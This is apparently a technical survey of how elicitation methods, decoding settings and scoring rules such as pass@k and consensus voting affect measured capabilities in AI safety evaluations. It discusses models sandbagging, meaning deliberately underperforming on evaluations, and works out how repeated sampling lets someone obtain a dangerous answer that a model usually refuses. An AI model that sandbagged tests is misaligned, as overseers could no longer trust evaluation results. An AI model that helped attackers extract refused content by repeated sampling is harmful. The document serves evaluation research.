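# Elicitation methods and the measurement of rare capabilities in AI model evaluations

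## What a capability evaluation claims, and how it can miss an ability

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run such tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some of the tests are for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a biological weapon, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. A language model's answers to the same task usually vary, and it may solve a problem in only two of a hundred tries. Whether a test finds that ability depends on how many answers the testers draw, how they score them and how much help they give the model. Elicitation is everything that evaluators do after training to draw out a model's best performance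 on a task. It includes prompts, tools, sampling, fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training) and scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns).

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual evaluation procedure. Evaluators work out how a model might cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxies, and take some protective step if it succeeds. This procedure relies on the often unstated assumption that a model probably lacks the dangerous ability if evaluators cannot get it to perform well on the proxies.

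### From "can it?" to "how often?"

A language model writes in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model computes again with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole output y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, in response to a prompt x is therefore a product:

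P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A prompt fixes a probability distribution over a model's outputs. The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that show it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of a query. A single sampled output shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but the elicitation probability can take any value from 0 to 1. Jones and colleagues found that for many queries it was small but not zero, often below 0.01.

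The standard formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. In a strict sense, then, a model can produce almost any text, including a flawless computer exploit, if only by chance. A useful claim about capability therefore has to include how often the model produces the result, and with which prompt, tools and sampling settings.

Researchers draw the line between "can" and "cannot" in different places. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which requires only that a correct answer lie within the model's distribution, and puts the cut-off at a probability of around one in a hundred to one in a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) uses two boundaries. Tasks below the lower one form a "null set", where the chance of success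 is negligible, and tasks above the upper one form a "feasible set", which the model solves dependably. Results between the two are erratic and include lucky guesses. The paper studies how training changes a model and sets this middle band aside. A safety evaluator can't ignore it, because a success rate of one in a thousand, though it looks like noise in a benchmark table, may be enough for an attacker who can run ten thousand attempts and tell which ones worked.

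### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what people can get it to do with effort, while its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody is trying to elicit the behaviour. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully.

None of these distinctions is very precise. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers no precise way to tell skills from propensities and uses a working definition instead. Test scores also mix the two. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so a low persuasion score might reflect either a missing skill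 or a missing inclination. General ability does not reliably indicate propensity either. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' rates of unsafe choices with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote between competing answers, and found only a weak relation.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) multiplies the rate at which a model agrees to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In a made-up example, a model that answers 5% of dangerous questions and scores 80% on the proxy gets 0.04. Removing its refusals would raise the figure to nearly 0.8 without adding any knowledge. The paper acknowledges that the product overestimates the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

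Rare capabilities and rare propensities matter for different reasons. A rare capability matters when someone wants the result, can sample repeatedly, and has a verifier, which is anything that can tell a successful output from a failed one, such as a unit test or an expert. An ability that appears in 1% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts. Without a verifier, the user can't pick out the roughly three good answers among the 300. A rare propensity can matter without anyone selecting for it, because deployed models produce so many outputs. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour that occurs once in ten million outputs happens about a hundred times daily, and a test of a thousand queries would almost certainly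 miss it.

### Thresholds and rule-out claims

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Those safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so a developer whose model is below the threshold has good reason to show that. To do so, the developer makes a rule-out claim, which is a claim based on evaluation results that a model lacks an ability or stays below a threshold.

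One success in any set-up is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it cannot would mean ruling out every set-up that anyone might try, and a test includes only a handful. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability and never upper ones. Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common class of memory error. With a new scaffold from another project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The model is long out of date, but the example still shows how much a score can depend on the set-up, because the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) were the same at 5% and at 100%.

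One success proves that a model's probability of solving a task is above zero, but not that the model is reliable or that the skill carries over from the test to the outside world. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five independent attempts, which guards against flukes.

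As for failures, Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let d be the probability that the evaluation would detect the ability if it were there. Assume no false alarms. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

Suppose π = 0.3 and the model fails every task. If the evaluation is strong, with d = 0.9, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 4%. If it is weak, with d = 0.3, the probability falls only to 23%. So Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure proves nothing by itself, though it can be good evidence when d is high. But evaluators seldom know d, which is in effect what Barnett and Thiergart are complaining about when they say no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation was optimal.

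### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance a stated, better-equipped effort could obtain from the same model. If S(M, e) is the score of model M under set-up e, then

gap = S(M, e₂) − S(M, e₁)

where e₁ is the set-up of the evaluation and e₂ the better-equipped one. For GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, the gap between the original test and a single attempt with Naptime's scaffold was 66 percentage points.

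A capability claim should state both set-ups. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues from an audit of published model evaluations that a claim omitting the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration. Papers often leave it out. Among the audit's full-text papers on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering), only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

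Nobody can measure the full shortfall, which is the distance to the model's best score over all possible set-ups, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and scaffold, and people keep inventing new ones. That best score must be at least as high as the score under e₂, so, sampling error aside, any measured gap is a lower bound on the full shortfall. McFadyen and colleagues also present their results as a lower bound, having deliberately chosen simple techniques to find a floor for what such methods can elicit.

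Fine-tuning makes the definition somewhat less clear because, as Redwood Research observes, training a model directly on a task may teach it the task. Redwood guesses that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. A high score after such training is poor evidence of what the model could do before it.

The better-equipped effort may also come after the evaluation. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, suggested adding a safety margin to evaluation results to allow for improvements that the developer makes before the next tests or that outsiders make with stolen weights. METR also gave advice on "elicitation gaps" in its guide to autonomy evaluations. The margin may have to be large, because AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved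 performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would.

A gap can have several causes:

- A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could do, which is why evaluators often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer without refusing.
- A poor prompt or a missing tool may leave the model unable to use knowledge that it has, as with GPT-4 Turbo before Naptime.
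- The token budget, the total number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt, may run out before the model finishes; when McFadyen and colleagues raised it from one million to ten million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average.
- The evaluators may draw too few samples, since ten attempts will miss a 1% ability about nine times in ten.
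- The rule that turns several answers into one score may throw away a success, as happens under consensus@k, which grades only the most common of k answers, when the correct answer is in the minority.
- The model may underperform on purpose, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging.

The effects of these causes can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that nine weaknesses would together leave 63% of a model's performance if each preserved 95% of it, and 39% if each preserved 90%. They acknowledge that their calculation simplifies by treating the weaknesses as independent, when more of one kind of help can partly make up for the lack of another.

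### Whom the elicitation stands in for

How good the elicitation has to be depends on what the evaluators are guarding against. In Redwood Research's working definition, a capability evaluation is a procedure that gives an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's position than it sounds, because the bound covers only that deployment and holds only as far as the developer can argue that the elicitation was at least as effective as any that could occur there.

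Redwood divides that argument in two. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could obtain by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. A red team plays the attacker, so the argument depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with those of a real attacker. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone-wolf terrorists they represent, but they do not outmatch the whole open-source community. Redwood therefore proposes that developers repeat the evaluation as public methods improve, which works only while the weights stay on secure servers. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) ties its elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in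 its threat models.

Generalization-bounding elicitation bounds the dangerous performance that deployment inputs might bring out without a skilled human working to extract it. The developer needs a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might in deployment, because something may hold the model back during the test but not afterwards. Redwood lists sandbagging, leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating how a human would respond instead of working out the most effective approach. Training a model to be helpful-only should remove a habit that shows up across many tasks, such as harm aversion, but it may not remove sandbagging that the model confines to a few strategically important tasks.

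The human-bounding claim is easier to defend, if only because there is something to compare the red team with. Barnett and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse and autonomous action separately. For misuse, evaluators have to elicit more from the model than attackers could. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access and models without safety training, although these may not be enough against a nation state. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that they have done so.

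### Three kinds of rarity

A model may show an ability in only a small fraction of its responses to the same prompt. Jones and colleagues describe queries about dangerous substances that a model usually refuses but occasionally answers with useful instructions. Since these responses differ only because of random sampling, evaluators can address the problem by drawing more samples or by computing the probability of such an answer directly.

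The ability may instead be rare across prompts, so that nearly every wording fails and one in a million works. Sampling more responses to the test prompts then doesn't help, because the test set probably doesn't contain a wording that works. A thousand random queries have about a 0.1% chance of including one, while a million random queries in deployment have about a 63% chance. A model that gives the dangerous answer to every prompt with a probability of one in a million has the same average rate, and the same chance of at least one bad output over a million fresh queries. But when only certain wordings work, anyone who finds one can use it every time and pass it on.

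A model may rarely complete a long task even if it usually succeeds at each step. One of the tests that McFadyen and colleagues analyse is The Last Ones, a simulated computer network in which a model must get through 32 steps to reach a final objective. Suppose a model managed each step with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It would complete all 32 in only 3.4% of attempts, and a set of five attempts would include no complete run about 84% of the time. Real agents can back up and retry, so this calculation is a simplification, but their results are also uneven. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. Yet its average progress over five attempts at The Last Ones levelled off below the full 32 steps, so at least one attempt fell short. More attempts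 would give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but each one could use up to 100 million tokens.

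## How decoding and voting rules treat a low-probability answer

Decoding is the step that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Evaluators choose the decoding procedure and how to turn several sampled answers into one score. For the same model, these choices can make an answer it has a 3% chance of giving easy or impossible to find.

### Decoding one output

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, write the rule as

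y_t = arg max_w P(w | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

where "arg max" picks out the token w with the highest probability. In principle each prompt then has one fixed output, so the model's score on a task is either 0 or 1. An answer with a probability of 2% will usually score 0, and so can an answer with a probability of 67%. Suppose a model starts its solution to an arithmetic problem with "First" 60% of the time and with "Let" 40% of the time. After "First", its next token leads to the answer 12 with a probability of 55% and to 15 with a probability of 45%. After "Let", it always reaches 15. Greedy decoding picks "First" and then 12. Over all paths, though, the probability of 15 is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.67.

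Greedy runs vary slightly. Joshi and colleagues explain that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on which other users' requests a server is handling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, a rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the text may then change. This variation can't replace sampling, because it matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic runs underestimate rare but dangerous outputs, which is true of any output that greedy decoding doesn't produce. A greedy run can also overestimate how often a model gives an answer, since an answer it gives 51% of the time when sampled may score 1.

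Sampling replaces the fixed choice with a random draw, so a 3% token comes up about three times in a hundred. Most systems let the user adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score u_i for each token i, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the probability at temperature T as

P_T(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

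Sampling at temperature T raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 97% and 3%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers, and the second token falls to 0.0009 / (0.9409 + 0.0009), or about 0.1%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots, and the second token rises to about 15%. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

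These changes multiply over a long output. If a correct answer depends on two such 3% choices, it appears about once in 1,100 samples at T = 1, once in 1.1 million at T = 0.5 and once in 45 at T = 2. But a high temperature also makes the model more likely to make mistakes on steps it normally gets right. If the correct token at every step of a 200-token solution has a probability of 99% and a single wrong token has the other 1%, the whole solution is correct 13% of the time at T = 1, 98% of the time at T = 0.5 and about five times in a billion at T = 2. The best temperature therefore depends on whether success takes a few unusual choices or a long run of ordinary ones.

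The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) studied Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. A version with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with 100. With many attempts, variety matters more than the quality of the typical sample.

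Top-p sampling can reduce a token's probability to zero, which temperature never does. At each step the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, rescales their probabilities and gives every other token a probability of zero. With the same two tokens at 97% and 3%, a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the first, and a million samples will never contain the second. A threshold of 0.99 keeps both. The two settings interact if the software applies temperature first. A temperature of 2 changes 97% and 3% to 85% and 15%, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps the second token, while a temperature of 0.5 lowers the second token's probability so much that even a threshold of 0.99 removes it.

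An answer becomes impossible to sample only if every token sequence that produces it contains a removed token. Longer sequences have more steps at which a token they need can be removed. In the worst case, a threshold of 0.95 cuts 5% of the probability at every step, and the 100-token outputs that survive originally had a combined probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling because two other methods produced poor text. Sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text, which they blamed on tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but together come up too often. Searching for the most probable text gave bland, repetitive loops. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below some probability can guarantee that every sampled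 token has a non-zero true probability, which the model's own estimate does not ensure. Both papers are about producing good text, but an evaluator looking for a rare ability can tolerate many bad samples if there is a way to pick out the good ones afterwards. Chen and colleagues used a top-p threshold of 0.95 in all their sampling, so even their scores for 100 attempts leave out any solution that needed a discarded token.

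### Several attempts and a way to check them

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is p, the ordinary success rate. Changing the temperature changes p and therefore pass@k for every k, and a top-p threshold can reduce both to zero.

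Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests. For three problems shown in their paper, a single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex model passed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At those rates, 100 independent samples would almost certainly include a correct solution to each of the first two problems and would have a 39% chance of including one for the third. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

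Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it. The obvious approach is to draw n samples, count the c successes and put c/n into the formula, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. It is too low on average, because the curve (1 − p)^k is steeper at small values of p. An estimate of p that falls short by some amount therefore raises the calculated failure rate by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. They use this instead:

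pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible sets of k samples from the n recorded, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen set contains no successes. The estimate is right on average because any k of the samples are k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over the possible sets doesn't change that expected value.

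Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 100 samples and the evaluators want pass@10. The unbiased estimate is 1 − C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 0.19. The biased method gives 0.183. The difference grows as k approaches n. After one success in ten samples, the biased method puts pass@10 at 65%, while the unbiased one puts it at 100% because the ten attempts included a success. Neither estimate is precise with so few successes. If there are no successes, the unbiased formula gives zero for every k, whether the true success rate is zero or one in a thousand. The formula also needs at least k samples. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) extends the estimator from pass-or-fail results to graded scores.

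A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values. Applying the formula to the average success rate instead usually gives a higher number and never a lower one, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. For example, two tasks with a success rate of 50% each have an average pass@10 of 99.9%. If a model always solves one task and never solves the other, its average success rate is also 50%, but its average pass@10 is only 50%. When many tasks have success rates close to zero, pass@k rises slowly as k grows. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of unsolved tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where a small α means many very hard tasks. With α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many samples.

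### Voting on short answers

For questions with short answers, a user without a verifier can still combine samples, by a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced as self-consistency. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many solutions, extracted the final answer a_i from each and returned the most common one:

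â = arg max_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

The term 1(a_i = a) is 1 if the i-th answer is a and 0 otherwise. The vote counts only final answers, so samples that reach the same answer by different reasoning are added together. In the "First" and "Let" example, a vote over many samples would return 15, while greedy decoding returns 12. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning leads to the same final answer more often than mistaken reasoning does.

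Consensus@k scores the most common answer among k samples. As k grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, by the law of large numbers. The most probable answer is therefore almost sure to win when k is large, so consensus@k on a single question tends to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also covers an exact tie between the right answer and one rival, where the limit is 1/2. Across a whole benchmark, consensus@k approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves this and shows that the gap to the limit shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

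The number of samples a vote needs to reliably return the most common answer depends on how far that answer is ahead. If its lead over the runner-up is γ and there are m possible answers, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that a vote over k samples returns it with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−kγ²/2). Because the lead is squared, halving it quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. The bound is conservative. With three answers at 50%, 30% and 20%, it guarantees 95% only with 185 or more samples, though a vote over 32 samples already returns the leading answer about 90% of the time.

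Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes majority voting between two possible answers. Each juror is right independently with probability p, and the jury follows the majority. As the jury grows, its chance of being right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) shows that following the majority minimises the probability of error when both answers are equally likely beforehand and the voters are better than chance.

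Repeated samples from one model fit the jury theorem's independence assumption better than human jurors do, because the samples have no contact with each other. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions of one model and found that attempts at the same problem were almost independent once they accounted for its difficulty. Voting fails on hard questions because the samples are wrong too often, and in the same way.

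With three or more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that the result depends on how the errors divide among the wrong answers. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40%. If a single wrong answer has the other 60%, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a very large vote is almost never right. If two wrong answers have 30% each, pass@k is the same, but a vote of three, with ties broken at random, is right 42% of the time and a very large vote is almost always right.

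Bay and Yearick studied voting using 256 recorded attempts at each of 500 competition problems by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. About 27% of single samples were right, and voting raised the score to 45%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so voting failed on many problems that the model had solved at least once. The voting score had levelled off by about 64 samples.

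A larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, answered GSM8K problems correctly 77% of the time with a single sample and 87% of the time when the answer was chosen by a vote among samples. Given 10,000 attempts per problem, it answered practically every problem correctly at least once. Some of those rare successes may be luck, because when the answer is a small whole number, wrong reasoning could easily produce it at least once in 10,000 attempts.

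Replacing the majority vote with another way of choosing among responses gains less with stronger models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems and drew 16 responses to each. The majority vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses 43% of the time, and in the other 57% no method of choosing among them could have found it.

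### One hundred questions scored three ways

An invented test shows how much the scores can differ. It has 100 short-answer questions at three levels of difficulty. Each question has one main wrong answer, with any remaining probability spread thinly over many others. Each question is sampled 32 times, a number developers have used for consensus scores in their safety reports. The last three columns give the expected number of questions counted as solved.

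| Questions | Right answer | Main rival | Pass@1 | Consensus@32 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | under 20% | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 30% | 50% | 9.0 | 2.9 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 5% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| All 100 | | | 50 | about 53 | about 96 |

On the 50 easiest questions, the vote corrects nearly all of the model's occasional mistakes. On the next 30, the right answer averages about 10 of the 32 votes, while the most common wrong answer averages 16, so the right answer wins only about one time in ten. On the hardest 20, each sample has a 5% chance of being right. The right answer has almost no chance of winning the vote, but the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

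Drawing more samples widens the gap between the consensus score and pass@k. At k = 100, the consensus score falls to about 50.3%, because the correct answer wins the vote by chance less often on the 30 middling questions, while pass@100 reaches 99.9%. An evaluator who saw only the mean accuracy of 50% and the consensus score of 53% could easily conclude that the model cannot answer about half the questions.

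A serious weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. On a question with four options, someone who guesses at random 32 times is right at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.75³², or 99.99%, so a pass@32 score on a multiple-choice test is meaningless. Consensus@32 for the same guesser stays at 25%, the chance rate for a single guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 32 random guesses succeed only about 3% of the time, and if the task is to write a working program or capture a password, the effect of chance is usually negligible. Pass@k is informative only on tasks like these, where accidental success is unlikely.

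### Voting on text and code

Two essays or two programs almost never match word for word, so a simple count of identical outputs doesn't work for them. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the count with a measure of similarity. Let u(y, y_j) be high when outputs y and y_j agree. From n samples, the method returns the one that agrees best with the others on average:

ŷ = arg max_y (1/n) Σ_j u(y, y_j)

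The rule minimises the expected disagreement with an output drawn from the model, which is the "risk" in its name. The model's own samples stand in for the unknown correct answer. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) defines consensus as the answer with the highest expected agreement. If agreement means an exact match between final answers, this is majority voting. For free text, agreement might mean shared words or shared meaning, and for programs it might be the fraction of test inputs on which two programs give the same output. When applied to a set of samples, the method is also called consensus reranking.

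Consensus reranking can select a rare correct output if the wrong outputs differ enough from one another. Suppose 2 of 20 sampled programs are correct and agree with each other on every input. If the other 18 are based on the same misunderstanding of the task, they might agree with each other on 90% of inputs and with the correct programs on 10%. Each wrong program then has an average agreement of 0.82 with the other 19, compared with 0.15 for each correct program, so the method returns a wrong one. But if the 18 all have different bugs and agree with any other program on only 10% of inputs, their average is 0.10 and the method returns a correct program. Dangerous questions often resemble the first case, because a model that usually refuses does so in similar words each time. Consensus reranking would then return a refusal even if two of the 20 samples contained a complete and correct answer.

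Some methods build a new text from the parts on which the samples agree. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, align several responses to the same prompt, keep the passages that appear in at least a set share of them, and have a second model smooth the result into fluent prose. This is meant to remove invented facts, which tend to differ between responses, but it also removes true facts that are rarely stated. With five responses and a required share of one half, a fact that appears in 10% of responses survives less than 1% of the time, though at least one of the five contains it 41% of the time. The method can also abstain when none of the original responses did. That is useful for a question with no answer, but an evaluator who read only the combined text would not know what the separate responses contained.

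### Selecting with an imperfect verifier

In best-of-n selection, a scoring model or checker rates n sampled outputs and the user submits the highest-rated one. The success rate equals pass@n if the ratings are perfect and pass@1 if they carry no information.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct programs, on HumanEval. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, the score rose to 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, and to 77.5% when they chose one that passed the unit tests. The model's probabilities were therefore a weak guide to which program was correct. Wang and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the solution gave a score of 74.1%, against 74.4% with equal votes, because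 the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

A checker that only accepts or rejects can err in two ways. Let t be the probability that it accepts a correct output and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the user submits a random output from among those accepted, the probability that it is correct is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

If a model answers correctly 1% of the time (p = 0.01), and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers (t = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), an accepted answer has only a 16% chance of being correct. Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept something, but doesn't raise the 16%. Lowering f to 0.001 raises it to 91%. For rare abilities, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers matters far more than the rate at which it accepts correct ones.

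Even the poor checker is useful to someone who can test the answers it accepts. Out of 300 samples, about three are correct, and the checker accepts around 18, including nearly all the correct ones. An attacker who couldn't test all 300 candidates might be able to test 18.

When the scorer rates outputs on a scale, the success rate of best-of-n selection can fall as n rises. With enough samples, selection returns the highest-rated output the model can produce, which may be an unusual wrong answer that the scorer overrates.

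Weighted voting combines selection with consensus by adding up the ratings of all samples that share an answer. Cheng and colleagues note that it becomes ordinary voting when all ratings are equal and is close to best-of-n selection when nearly every answer is different. Wu and colleagues prove that the limit on its accuracy depends on each answer's probability multiplied by the rating of the solutions that lead to it. In the 100-question test, a right answer at 30% beats a rival at 50% if its average rating is more than 5/3 times as high. A scorer that gave right answers twice the rating of wrong ones would therefore raise the limit from 50% to 80%. The last 20 questions would still be answered wrongly, because an answer at 5% needs a rating more than 12 times as high to beat a rival at 60%.

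Without an outside checker, a model can only rate its own answers. Cheng and colleagues tried four kinds of self-rating on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Asking the model whether its answer was correct worked well in most settings, but how useful any rating was depended on the selection method and the model's ability. Ma and Zhang instead tested whether new responses could correct the original vote. When the same model reasoned through the problem eight more times, the new responses almost never overturned the vote, as expected, since they came from much the same distribution. When the model wrote eight programs and a new answer was accepted only if at least six agreed on it, the method corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Requiring only five programs to agree corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases but overturned 0.67 correct ones. These gains are small,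 and a program that runs may still solve the wrong problem.

### Which score fits which actor

Pass@k applies to someone who can check results or tolerate k − 1 failures. A person writing an exploit for widely used software can install a copy, run each attempt against it and discard what doesn't work. The cost of sampling and checking then limits k. A low consensus score is almost no evidence that such a person could not succeed, because they have no reason to choose among attempts by vote.

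Failures often have a price, which puts many attackers somewhere between pass@k and pass@1. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to discovery with probability d, and that discovery ends the campaign. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds before being caught with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, an attacker's chance of succeeding before being discovered is about 50% when one failure in a hundred leads to discovery (d = 0.01) and 17% when one in twenty does (d = 0.05). When d = 1, the first failure leads to discovery, so the attacker has a single try and succeeds with probability p, which is pass@1. Pass@1 also applies to an ordinary user who reads one answer and acts on it.

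Consensus@k applies to someone who can ask many times but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a novice with a chemistry question and no laboratory may be able to do no better than follow the most common answer. A low consensus score is reasonable evidence that the model would be of little help to that novice. This no longer holds once the novice finds an expert to consult or a cheap experiment to run, because either one can be used to check the answers.

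Evaluators who store every sampled output with its grade can calculate pass@1, pass@k and consensus@k from the same set, so they don't have to choose which kind of actor to model before they start. They can't calculate pass@1 or pass@k if they store only the winning answer.

An operator who needs a system to work every time needs to know the probability that all k attempts succeed, often written pass^k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is p^k. When c of n sampled attempts succeed, C(c, k) / C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate, by the same argument as for the pass@k estimator. On the 100-question test, the chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly five times out of five is 16.5%, although the mean accuracy is 50%. The same formula applies to safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, independently on each attempt,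 has a 37% chance of refusing it 1,000 times in a row, so a person who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the model to comply at least once (pass@1000).

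## Experiments that change only the decoding rule

Several research groups have measured how much a score depends on decoding by keeping the model, questions and grading fixed and changing only how they sample or combine outputs. Models trained to forget something make good test cases because the evaluator knows which answers the model should no longer give.

### Greedy decoding against 1,024 samples

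Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or hazardous biology, from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Researchers usually check the result by asking about the removed material and reading one greedy answer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) compared greedy answers with many sampled ones.

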